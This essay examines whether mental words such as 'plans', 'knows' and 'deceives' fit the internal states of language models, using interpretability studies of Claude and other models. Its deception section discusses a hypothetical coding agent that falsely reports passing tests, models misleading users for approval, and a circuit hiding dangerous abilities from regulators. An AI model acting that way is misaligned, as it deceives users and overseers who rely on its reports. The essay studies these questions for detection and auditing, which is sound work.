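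To see whether a trained network is any different, we need to separate a representation's vehicle (here, the "spider" pattern in Claude) from its content (what the pattern is about). Williams and colleagues point out that these raise different research questions, because we can ask what a network represents without knowing which patterns represent it. We can also find a vehicle and be wrong about its content. The "ant" swap, for example, would presumably have worked just as well if the original pattern had been about arachnids or the English word "spider".

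Philosophers disagree about what makes a state about one thing rather than another. The table applies the main answers to the "spider" pattern.

| What fixes the content | Evidence that the pattern is about spiders | Can training on text supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The information the state carries | It is active when spiders are present and inactive otherwise | Only indirectly, through what people write about spiders |
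| The function it acquired in training | Training kept the pattern because responding to spiders improved the network's predictions | Yes, but the function might concern only words |
| Structural correspondence with the world | Its relations to the patterns for ants and scorpions mirror relations between the animals | Yes, for relations that texts reflect |
| Its use by later parts of the network | Changing it changes later steps in ways that make sense for spiders | Yes, though the final result is always more text |

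Information in a model's activations is the easiest evidence to find, and therefore the weakest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper describes a similar result for a copy of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A probe could predict from the activations, better than chance, whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, although the network had never learned to use that information. The paper recommends comparing every finding with a randomised copy of the network, and calls even that an undemanding test.

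Mistakes are also hard to explain by information alone. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, the researchers also checked that the feature was most active only when the bridge was present, since otherwise it might have been a feature for bridges or famous landmarks. It still responded weakly to similar bridges. If content is just whatever a state responds to, those other bridges are part of the feature's content, and responding to them is never a mistake.

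If a state has the function of representing one thing, responding to another can count as an error. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that language models meet this condition because training selects internal states for their effects, much as evolution selects traits. The untrained network's "papers" feature doesn't qualify because it has no such history. But training rewards a language model for predicting words, so it could select a pattern that tracks talk of spiders without giving it the function of tracking spiders. To support the claim that the pattern has that function, researchers could follow it through training and check that removing it makes predictions worse on texts about spiders, including those that never use the word. This would show that the pattern's function isn't tied to one word, but that function could still be to track descriptions of spiders.

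Structural correspondence suits language models better, because texts contain a lot of information about how things are related. If a network's patterns for cities are arranged like the cities themselves, it has something like a map. But a map and its mirror image have the same distances, so distances alone can't show which patterns stand for eastern cities and which for western ones. And if researchers may choose any mapping, they can find a correspondence almost anywhere, as with unrestricted mappings in causal abstraction. They therefore have to show that the network uses the arrangement.

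Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that information works well for perception, but that use is a better guide for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use is often compatible with several contents, though, and researchers can misread it. When they raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what Claude says, but only at a strength Claude never uses. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, examined features that researchers use to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Most of the effective ones responded to a token's position in the text, not to harmful intent, so it would have been wrong to label them "harmful request" because they worked.

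Chalmers says that theories of content increasingly combine information and use. Requiring both is also the most practical standard for a label, because tests of information and tests of use catch different errors. Tests of use would rule out the random BERT's "sentiment" label, and checking what activates the jailbreak features would show that they respond to position.

If Hilary Putnam is right, no evidence from inside a network can fully settle what a state is about. He imagined a planet whose rivers and seas contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition, and argued that people there would mean that liquid by "water", even if everything in their heads were the same as in ours. Chalmers suggests either counting facts about the environment as part of the evidence or accepting a narrower content, such as "the clear liquid around here". Claude is connected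 to spiders through the writing of people who saw them, and philosophers disagree about whether a network can inherit meanings in this way.

### From concepts to propositions

Even if every label were right, researchers would mostly have a list of concepts. If "Texas", "Spain" and "larger" were all active, they couldn't tell from this which place the network represents as larger. Chalmers gives a more alarming example, in which "kill" and "humans" are active and the system might be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

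A whole proposition still wouldn't be enough, because a system that represents that a war has broken out might believe it or want it. Philosophers call states like belief and desire propositional attitudes. Chalmers proposes that researchers try to read these out of AI systems, and ideally build a "thought log" that lists them as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. To avoid having to settle first whether AI systems have minds, he also allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, such as a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees.

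Existing methods can do parts of this. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the pattern for a black piece on one square to the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The activations carried information about the board and the network used it, which is good evidence for something like a belief about the board. But the researchers had to know the true state of the board to train the probes, and the true state is much harder to know outside a game.

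Other researchers combined three probes, one for names, one for countries and one for which name belonged with which country, to read out propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This solves the problem with "Texas", "Spain" and "larger" in a small, prearranged domain. Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody specified in advance, but most of these seem to stand for concepts rather than propositions, and some may not represent anything. For example, Anthropic's "sycophancy" feature is active when Claude flatters people, but a system could flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

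Researchers have also edited a network so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and included advice to fly there to see it. But when they gave it the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would probably have completed the sentence that way.

Above all, researchers still have no general way to tell whether a network treats a proposition as true, likely or desirable. Probes work for belief-like states because researchers can compare those states with the facts, but they have no similar list of a network's true goals to train a probe on. Many models write out their reasoning in full sentences, but these sentences are often an inaccurate record of what happened inside the model. Chalmers expects the project to take decades, and it would also need a better theory of which computational states count as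 which attitudes.

### What a well-tested label supports

Suppose a feature labelled "Texas" is active whenever a text concerns Texas, whether or not the text names the state, and inactive for Ohio and Florida. The feature reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder, and nothing like it appears in a randomised copy of the network. Replacing it with the feature for another state, at normal strength, makes the network name that state's capital. The researchers can then say that the feature tracks Texas in the network's input and that later steps use the feature to find the capital.

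People supply the name, but the feature would still track Texas and the model would still use it if the feature had only a number, so Searle's challenge doesn't apply to this part of the claim. But the man in the Chinese room could do the same arithmetic without knowing that it had to do with Texas, so for Searle the tests wouldn't show intentionality. Grzankowski, by contrast, thinks that the Chinese room lacks sensitivity to what its symbols mean, and that language models seem to be acquiring some. If tracking and use are all there is to being about something, the feature is about Texas, but that conclusion relies on a theory of content as well as on the experiments.

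## Deciding which mental words the evidence supports

Searle wrote in 1980 that nobody supposes a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire will burn down the neighbourhood, or that a simulated rainstorm will leave us all drenched. He asked why anyone would then think that a simulation of understanding understands anything. The usual reply is that some simulations produce the real thing, since a simulated sum is a sum.

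Even when a circuit passes every test of its steps and labels, we may be unsure whether to call what it does reasoning. Going through the right steps may be enough for reasoning, as it is for doing a sum, or reasoning may require something more, as a storm does, since a computer can simulate a storm without producing wind or rain.

### A proof is a proof

People in cognitive science told Searle that brains and computers both process information, whereas fires and rainstorms don't. He answered that if you type "2 plus 2 equals?", the computer types "4", but it has no idea that "4" means 4. In his view, computers don't process information in the sense that people do when they think about arithmetic. They do so only in the sense of taking something in and putting something else out, which typewriters, stomachs and hurricanes also do. Still, Searle allowed that his desk adding machine had "calculating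 capacities but no intentionality", so he accepted that it got sums right and denied only that this took a mind.

A simulated storm is not a real storm because it involves no water, but a simulated sum is a real sum because an answer of 4 is correct whether it comes from neurons, silicon or an abacus. "Reasoning" is harder to classify because people use the word both for reaching a conclusion that follows from the premises and for seeing that it follows.

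The AI proofs of 2026 make it easier to separate these two meanings. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later that day. The conjecture concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For large tables there are shortcuts to the determinant, and the conjecture says that there are none as good for the permanent. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications for an *n* × *n* table must grow at least as fast as

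exp(*C* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *C*. A polynomial such as *n*⁵ equals exp(5 × log *n*), so the permanent eventually needs more steps than any polynomial allows.

Both proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Aaronson says this certifies them well beyond what journals normally require. They are proofs regardless of what produced them, just as 4 is a sum regardless of what did the adding, so mathematicians can build on them without asking whether the models that wrote them have minds.

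Searle could agree with all of this and reply that producing a valid derivation isn't the same as grasping it. Lean supports his point, since it checks every step of a proof and hardly anyone thinks it understands the theorem. Mathematicians draw the same distinction about themselves. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof of a problem he had left open in 2016. He presumes that the proof is correct, partly because there is supposed to be a Lean version, but says he will need some time to digest it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

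However, checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Lean could check a proof only after something had picked out a few useful steps from an enormous number of useless ones. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that an OpenAI model had generated all the main ideas, which they had then checked, simplified and clarified. We assume that people who come up with such ideas understand the problem, but inferring from the ideas alone that the model understands it in the same way would be the ascription fallacy.

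So reasoning in the first sense, deriving conclusions that follow, is like the sum, and these models do it. The proofs don't settle whether the models understand why the conclusions follow, or how the networks found the steps. People who look inside the networks will describe what they find differently, depending on which theory of the mind they hold.

### If mental states are functional states

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) sets out what someone must accept to say literally that a language model is 70% confident in an answer. The model must have the same kind of mental state as a confident human, not merely a similar one. For that to be possible, brains and chips must both be able to have this kind of state. The simplest way to secure this is to accept functionalism and add that the roles that define mental states are computational.

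On this view, the storm is the wrong comparison for any mental state. If part of a network does what confidence does, the network is confident, and interpretability researchers could discover this. It is hard to say how much of what confidence does that part must do. A confident person bets more, hesitates less, doesn't bother to look things up, and is surprised to be wrong. A state that only makes the network write "perhaps" less often does little of this.

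If the functional role that defines a mental state is too simple, almost anything has mental states. Searle asked his readers what it would take for a thermostat to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or dogmatic. If thermostats had beliefs, he argued, a theory of belief would no longer explain what distinguishes minds from livers and telephones. Functionalists can answer by requiring a more complex role, but that also makes it harder for a language model to qualify.

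In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, because they think representations alone don't amount to beliefs and desires. In the 2024 preprint, they discuss the worry that a believer must be able to change its mind when it meets strong evidence, whereas a network's weights stay fixed after training. One answer distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which people keep even while asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at a given moment. Chalmers suggests that a network would encode dispositional beliefs in its weights and occurrent beliefs in its activations. Since activations change with the prompt, a network might have occurrent beliefs even if it had no dispositional ones.

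### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and give evidence for each from inside neural networks.

In conceptual understanding, a network connects the many forms in which one thing appears. Examples include the Golden Gate Bridge feature and a feature for eyes, which responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in a smiley, and code that draws eyes.

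State-of-the-world understanding consists of connections between features that record facts. An MLP block can store such a connection in its weights. When the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge comes in, the block adds patterns for San Francisco and for 1937, the year the bridge opened. Interventions have confirmed that MLP blocks make most of these connections. But the best evidence for this tier comes from the network that plays Othello, because it has to keep its facts up to date. A single move in Othello can flip many discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. The network still made legal moves when its training excluded every game with a certain opening, about a quarter of all possible games.

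Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who points out that one can find jet streams in a climate model even if it has no variable for them, yet nobody says the model understands jet streams. They reply that the Othello board is unusually easy to read from the network's activations. A linear probe can read every square once researchers label discs "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The directions for neighbouring squares also lie near each other, and changing a square in the activations changes the network's moves.

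The last point doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because shifting the jet stream in a climate model would change its weather too. The arrangement of the squares doesn't either, since Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge they haven't shown that the network uses it. The "mine" and "yours" result is stronger, because it suggests that the network keeps the board in a form its next steps can easily use. But the network seems to rely less on the board towards the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough.

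At the top is principled understanding, in which a network replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them all. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means that the count starts again at 0 after 112. The sum 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. At first the network got the training examples right and other sums wrong, as one would expect if it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the other sums right as well. It had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle and addition as rotation. Leaving out some weights, it gives each possible answer *c* the score

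score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

where the sum is over five values of *k*, each standing for a circle that turns at a different speed. For *c* = 13, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, which is a whole number of turns on every circle, so every cosine is 1. For *c* = 12, a circle with *k* = 1 gives 0.998, which is hardly any lower, but one with *k* = 40 would give −0.61. The fast circles rule out the neighbours of the right answer, and the slow ones rule out numbers further away.

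Beckmann and Queloz say that this circuit meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding. But a programmer could write the same formula in one line, and few people would say that the line of code understands addition. The network found the rule for itself, but that can't be essential to understanding, since students can understand a rule that a teacher has told them. Beckmann and Queloz also point out that the network can't revise the rule once training ends, and that networks use crude shortcuts alongside their best mechanisms. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task, and their tiers are useful for that whether or not the top tier is literally understanding.

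### Interpreting behaviour

Dennett asks what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. If we can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen, for him there is no further question about whether it really wants to. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies a view of this type, interpretationism, to language models. According to interpretationism, people have beliefs because the hypothesis that they have them explains what they do and would do, not because of their inner workings or conscious experience. The paper argues that when a language model uses a new name to refer to something, the hypothesis that it has beliefs and intentions explains this well. It concludes that anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should become more confident that language models have these states.

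In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of someone who believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new word, so we can use it without accepting their theory. He leaves open whether language models have beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the word useful for saying, for example, that Claude seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important.

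The word "quasi-believe" has a drawback for interpretability because it depends only on behaviour. A system that just looked up replies in an enormous table could quasi-believe the same things as Claude. Someone who says that a network quasi-believes a bridge is closed hasn't told us which internal state to change, or whether there is one.

An interpretive view can still take internals into account. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson asked how we could work out what someone believes and wants from behaviour alone, whereas David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the person. In Lewis's version, circuits would count as evidence and could help us decide between two interpretations that fit the same behaviour, such as that a network wants to be helpful or that it wants approval.

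### Refusing the words

*AI and World Models* (2026) rejects mental terms altogether, stating that there are "no beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence" inside a language model. According to the paper, people think otherwise because they instinctively attribute a mind to anything that can hold even a partly sensible conversation. Because the models are trained on human writing, they also produce sentences like "I feel" and "I believe", which encourage the mistake.

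This is a good reason to distrust our impressions and the models' reports about themselves. It doesn't show that the models lack these states, since we would have the same instinct if they had them. Denying that the models are intelligent is the hardest part to defend after VP ≠ VNP, unless "intelligence" means more than the ability to solve hard problems.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends a narrower refusal. It argues that words have meaning only if their user has the right kind of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. It also argues that people can still get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the outputs. If the paper is right, mathematicians can learn from Anthropic's proof that the permanent is hard to compute, although the model meant nothing by it.

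People who refuse to use mental words for a network's states can still accept every experiment and refer to the states by number. But Chalmers thinks an explanation based only on algorithms might predict everything a network does and still be too complicated for people to follow. It would also leave out the system's reasons for its actions and what different systems have in common.

### The metaphor dilemma

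The case for using mental words on the weak reading goes like this:

1. An account explains a network's output if it correctly says which internal states the output depends on, and how.
2. On the weak reading, a mental word in the account says only that certain states play a certain causal role. **(the disputed premise)**
3. Experiments on the network can show that the states play this role, whatever the right theory of mind is.
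4. Therefore, researchers can use mental words to explain a network's output without showing that it has a mind.

A critic can attack premise 2 with a dilemma. Suppose researchers say a network plans. If "plans" is only a metaphor, like saying an automatic door knows when to open, they could delete the word and the description of the circuit would explain just as much. If they mean it literally, they have to defend a theory of planning. The dilemma has the same form as Searle's objection to "information processing".

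Researchers can avoid this problem by stating in advance which functions a state must have before they apply a mental word to it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a general procedure of this sort. Researchers list the functions of beliefs, desires and intentions separately, and if a state satisfies exactly one list, they conclude that it is a state of that kind. To call a state a "plan", they might require that it corresponds to a later part of the output and shapes the earlier part, as in the walking directions example.

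When researchers use "plans" in this way, the word is more than a metaphor, because the claim that a network plans could be false. They don't need a theory of what it is like to plan or of what the network wants. The word also adds something to a description of the circuit, because networks with different wiring can meet the same definition. If a network plans in this sense, we can predict that changing its state for a later step will change the earlier steps, even if nobody has mapped its circuit yet.

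Functionalists may object that this is what planning is, so the researchers have chosen the literal option after all. They may be right, but the researchers don't need to settle that. Functionalists can draw a stronger conclusion from the same experiment if they can defend their theory and the list of functions is complete.

More seriously, researchers could write a definition that nearly everything meets. They should first try it on cases that ought to fail, such as a thermostat or a network with random weights. A definition can also be too vague to test. Nonzero defines understanding as using information-processing structures "functionally comparable" to those critical to understanding in the human brain. We don't know which structures those are, so we can't yet check whether a network has comparable ones. The definition also makes a claim about a network depend on facts about people.

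Readers may still read more into "plans" than the definition contains, and a prefix like "quasi-" won't necessarily prevent that. Some will take "quasi-belief" to mean a fake belief, although Chalmers's definition doesn't imply this. Printing the definition next to the claim is safer. A mental word without a definition is still open to the dilemma.

### What each verb requires

The table gives a possible weak definition for each of seven common verbs. The last column lists something that many people would also expect.

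| Verb | What the weak reading requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| represents | A state tracks something, and later steps use it accordingly | Intentionality in Searle's sense |
| retrieves | A cue brings up stored information that the prompt didn't contain, and the output depends on it | The experience of remembering |
| infers | The conclusion depends on states for the premises, and changes correctly when they change | Seeing that the conclusion follows |
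| plans | A state for a later part of the output shapes the earlier part | Wanting the result |
| knows | The network stores true information and can use it for many different questions | Belief and justification |
| understands | Whatever the researchers specified in advance, such as one procedure for all cases | Grasp, and perhaps experience |
| deceives | The output departs from what the network represents as true, because of what the listener will then believe | A literal intention, and blame |

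"Retrieves" and "infers" are easy to confuse, because a network may have stored the conclusion along with the premises. Researchers can rule this out by using premises that can't have been in the training data. Suppose the prompt states that Nora's parcel is in the blue van, that the blue van is in Leeds and that the red van is in Hull. If the network outputs "Leeds" as the parcel's location, it may have combined the first two facts, or it may have copied the first city in the text. To test this, researchers could change the internal state that represents the parcel as being in the blue van so that it represents the parcel as being in the red van. If the network is inferring the answer, it should now output "Hull".

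A procedure can be general without being an inference. Many networks contain a circuit called an induction head. When a token reappears, the circuit finds what followed it earlier and makes the network more likely to predict the same continuation. This works for "Harry Potter" and for random strings. Beckmann and Queloz regard the circuit as a step towards principled understanding, but it only copies, and in the van example it would have nothing useful to copy.

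"Knows" is the only verb in the table that requires something to be true outside the network, so researchers can't establish it from activations alone. Knowing something also requires being able to use it flexibly. Nonzero mentions a language model that correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. That model retrieved a name, but we would hesitate to say it knew that the two were mother and son. Chalmers compares models whose answers depend on how they are asked to people who are in between believing something and not believing it.

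Without a definition, "understands" is the least informative of these verbs, because people can reasonably use it to mean any of Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers, or something none of them covers. Researchers can often replace it with one of the other verbs without losing meaning.

### Deception

Companies and outside evaluators want to use interpretability to find out whether a model is deceiving them, so using "deceives" loosely can have practical consequences. Williams and colleagues give the standard philosophical definitions. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief. To lie is to assert something false that one doesn't believe. A footballer's feint deceives without being a lie, and a novelist writes false sentences without doing either. By these definitions, a network can deceive only if it has intentions, and it can lie only if it has beliefs and can make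 assertions. Philosophers disagree about whether any network meets these conditions.

Under a weaker definition, a model deceives if it keeps giving misleading answers in situations where users predictably misread them. This requires only a causal claim about outputs and users, which may be all a consumer regulator needs. But Williams and colleagues point out that this definition gives no reason to look inside the model. Researchers who hope to detect deception from activations must think that some internal state distinguishes it from honest error.

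In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe to tell from a network's activations whether a statement was true. But the statements were in the network's input, so the network wasn't asserting them, let alone lying. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes like this one had trouble generalising to new kinds of statement, and argued that a state isn't a belief unless the network uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built better data sets and used interventions to check that the states affected the output. Their results are good evidence for something like belief, which Herrmann and Levinstein think comes in degrees, but they don't show that a network intends anything.

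As with flattery, the activation of a feature labelled "deception" doesn't show that the network is deceiving anyone. A network could mislead people without activating any concept of what it was doing, and it could activate the concept of deception while summarising a spy novel. An alarm based on this feature might miss the first case and go off in the second.

Defining a mental word in advance can make it easier to decide whether the evidence supports using it. Suppose a hypothetical coding agent reports that all its tests passed when they failed. There are at least four possible explanations for the false report, and they predict different results when researchers intervene.

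| Explanation | Does the network represent the failure? | Which change should make the report accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | No | Correcting its state for the test results |
| Habit | Yes, but the report doesn't depend on it | Weakening whatever makes it write "passed" every time |
| Playing a part | Yes | Removing the state for "this is only a sample report" |
| Deception | Yes | Changing its state for what the user will believe, so that it represents the user as already knowing about the failure |

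Only the last row requires the network to represent the user's beliefs. To test for this, researchers would have to change that representation directly. If they only told the network that the user had seen the test log, it could report accurately for another reason, such as having learned to copy from logs. They would also need evidence that the network gives the false report in order to make the user believe it. For instance, they might find a state that represents getting the user's approval, and show that the false report depends on the link between that state and the representation of the user's beliefs. The network would then have something that functions like an intention to deceive, which functionalists could call an intention but Searle would not.

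The evidence an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. To block false reports, the auditor only needs to know which state causes them, whatever we call it. To say that the network lied, the auditor also needs evidence that it represented the truth and asserted the opposite. Predicting what it will do next requires still more evidence, about why it made the false report. Training the agent to describe test results accurately may solve the problem if the false report was a habit, but if the agent was pursuing approval by misleading people, the same training might only teach it to mislead them in some other way. So even people with no interest in philosophy of mind have reason to look for states that work like intentions. Blaming the network would require that it literally had intentions, which evidence about its circuits cannot establish without a theory of mind.

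Evidence of deception also doesn't settle what to do about it. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that a standard method might flag as the same "deceptive" mechanism. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a possible diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to get emergency help. Williams and colleagues would remove only the first. By the usual definition, the other two may not be deceptive, since withholding information needn't give anyone a false belief.

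Refusing to use the word "deception" can also mislead readers. An auditor who thinks that deception requires real beliefs and intentions, and that language models have neither, could truthfully report that a model doesn't deceive anyone, even if it regularly conceals failed tests. Readers should therefore check what the auditor would have counted as deception before relying on a report of "no deception found".

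## Three findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku judged step by step

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons in two steps, plans its rhymes, and adds numbers by one method while describing another. Anthropic had released the model in October 2024, and newer Claude models may work differently. Researchers have since found similar two-step circuits in other models. The planning result has been harder to reproduce, and several models that write passable couplets seem to choose their rhymes late. Researchers still disagree about which algorithm language models use for addition.

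### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues asked whether it works out the state first or has memorised the answer. They concluded that it "performs genuine two-step reasoning internally" while also using a shortcut.

Without the word "reasoning", the claim is that "Dallas" activates a pattern for Texas, which combines with a pattern for capitals to make Claude more likely to output "Austin". If so, replacing the Texas pattern with one for another state should change which capital Claude outputs. The claim covers one network and one prompt, and implies nothing about how people answer the question.

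The researchers traced these connections in an attribution graph, then tested them in Claude itself by pushing groups of features below zero. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features that make Claude name a capital, and Claude named the capitals of other states instead. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made it continue with something other than a capital. So the network identifies the state and determines what to say about it at least partly separately.

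The researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found a group of features for California. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Yang and colleagues had examined the two hops separately and treated their occurring together as a sign of two-hop reasoning. The California swap goes further because it changes the result of the first hop and shows that the second hop uses that result.

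The graph also contains direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", and this shortcut is harder to assess. Claude answered "Sacramento" after the swap even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas, but that doesn't show the shortcut is weak, because the researchers had pushed "Texas" below zero and added "California", which both worked against it. A better test would be to set "Texas" to exactly zero without adding another state. If Claude still answered "Austin", the two steps would be real but unnecessary on this prompt.

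The graph comes from a cross-layer transcoder, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed that such transcoders can merge two steps into one. Whether this fault makes a finding of two steps more or less believable depends on how often the tool shows a middle step that isn't there. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it shows a middle step for 40 out of 100 answers that have one and for 4 out of 100 that don't. Seeing a middle step then multiplies the odds that there is one by 40/4, or 10. If the tool missed more steps and showed only 20 out of 100, with the same 4 false alarms, the odds would go up only fivefold. So missing some steps doesn't by itself make the steps the tool does show more credible.

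However, the penalty that causes this fault also makes the transcoder less likely to invent steps. Invented steps should therefore be rare, although we don't know how rare in a network like Claude. On balance, I expect the fault to strengthen the case for the Texas step slightly. It weakens the case for the shortcut, because a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin" is what we would see if the transcoder had merged the two steps. The California swap matters more than either consideration, since it changed Claude's own output.

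The researchers gave the name "Texas" to a group of features that don't all respond to the same thing. One responds to text about law and government in Texas. The label still seems right for the group as a whole, and the matching "California" group, found on the Oakland prompt, had the expected effect on the Dallas prompt. For places that aren't US states, the researchers had to activate the features more strongly to change the answer. Perhaps the next step in the circuit works best with patterns for states, in which case "Texas, the US state" would be a more accurate label.

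Later experiments make it unlikely that the result on this prompt was a fluke. Swapping the middle term also worked on most of the two-hop prompts Anthropic tried on newer Claude models, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) notes that two-hop circuits in the small model Gemma 2 2B look similar to Claude's. But *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) starts from earlier findings that models struggle with two-hop questions when they can't write out their reasoning. Dallas, Texas and Austin also appear together in many texts, so success on this prompt doesn't show that Claude can link any two facts it has stored.

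Lindsey and colleagues collected no data on people. Many people probably think of Texas before answering "Austin", but a Texan may just know the answer, and we would need response times or errors to compare people with Claude.

So "two-step reasoning" is justified for this prompt on the weak reading. "Retrieves two facts in turn" would be more exact, because both facts came from Claude's weights, but "reasoning" also conveys that the capital Claude looked up depended on which state it had found.

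### A rhyme for "grab it"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers announced that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", which in this couplet means seven words. The alternative was that Claude started the line with no ending in mind and found a rhyme when it got there. According to Anthropic, the researchers had set out to show that Claude doesn't plan ahead.

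The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before Claude had written a word of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit" much more often. When they added a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green". They tried the same changes at other positions in the prompt, but only changes at the line break made a difference.

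This last result isn't very surprising for "rabbit", because its features were active only at the line break and there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. The result for "green" is more informative, because the researchers could have added it anywhere, but adding it at other positions didn't work.

Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study) count a network as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to output that word and to write a context that suits it. Given "The capital of Texas", a network may already have "Austin" active, but it would write "is" next anyway, so the active word alone doesn't show planning. By contrast, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on whether the network is going to write "accountant". Qwen-3 14B usually gets such cases right, and it became less likely to write "an"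 when Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word.

Claude's couplet seems to meet both conditions. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". There is some evidence that Claude weighed two options, since it had patterns for both endings and weakening one led to the other.

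Beyond this couplet, the evidence is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. But a line can end with the injected word without leading up to it. "And all the world is wet and green" suits a poem about rain, but in a poem about a bot named Claude, the injection produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where "green" looks like a last-minute insertion. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder failed to capture these features in the other poems, or Claude didn't plan those rhymes.

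One of the successful "rabbit" injections they show ends in "hare". This suggests that the feature represents the animal as much as the word, although only the word rhymes with "grab it". The "green" feature likewise responds to the word green in many different contexts. So "rabbit" is a reasonable label for the feature, while "planned word" describes only its role in this poem. This doesn't count against calling the process planning, since a person who plans to say "rabbit" presumably doesn't have a special concept of rabbits for the purpose either.

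Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude, so they have looked for similar rhyme planning in models with public weights. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested. To find out whether the models use this information, they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, at the best layer, the second line switched to the new rhyme in 63% of samples (95% interval 48% to 78%), based on only five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, and both models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

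Hanna and Ameisen describe how a network can rhyme that way. Qwen-3 14B starts the second line with little planning. Later, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active, and attention brings over the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the model to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal success rate of 60%. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did.

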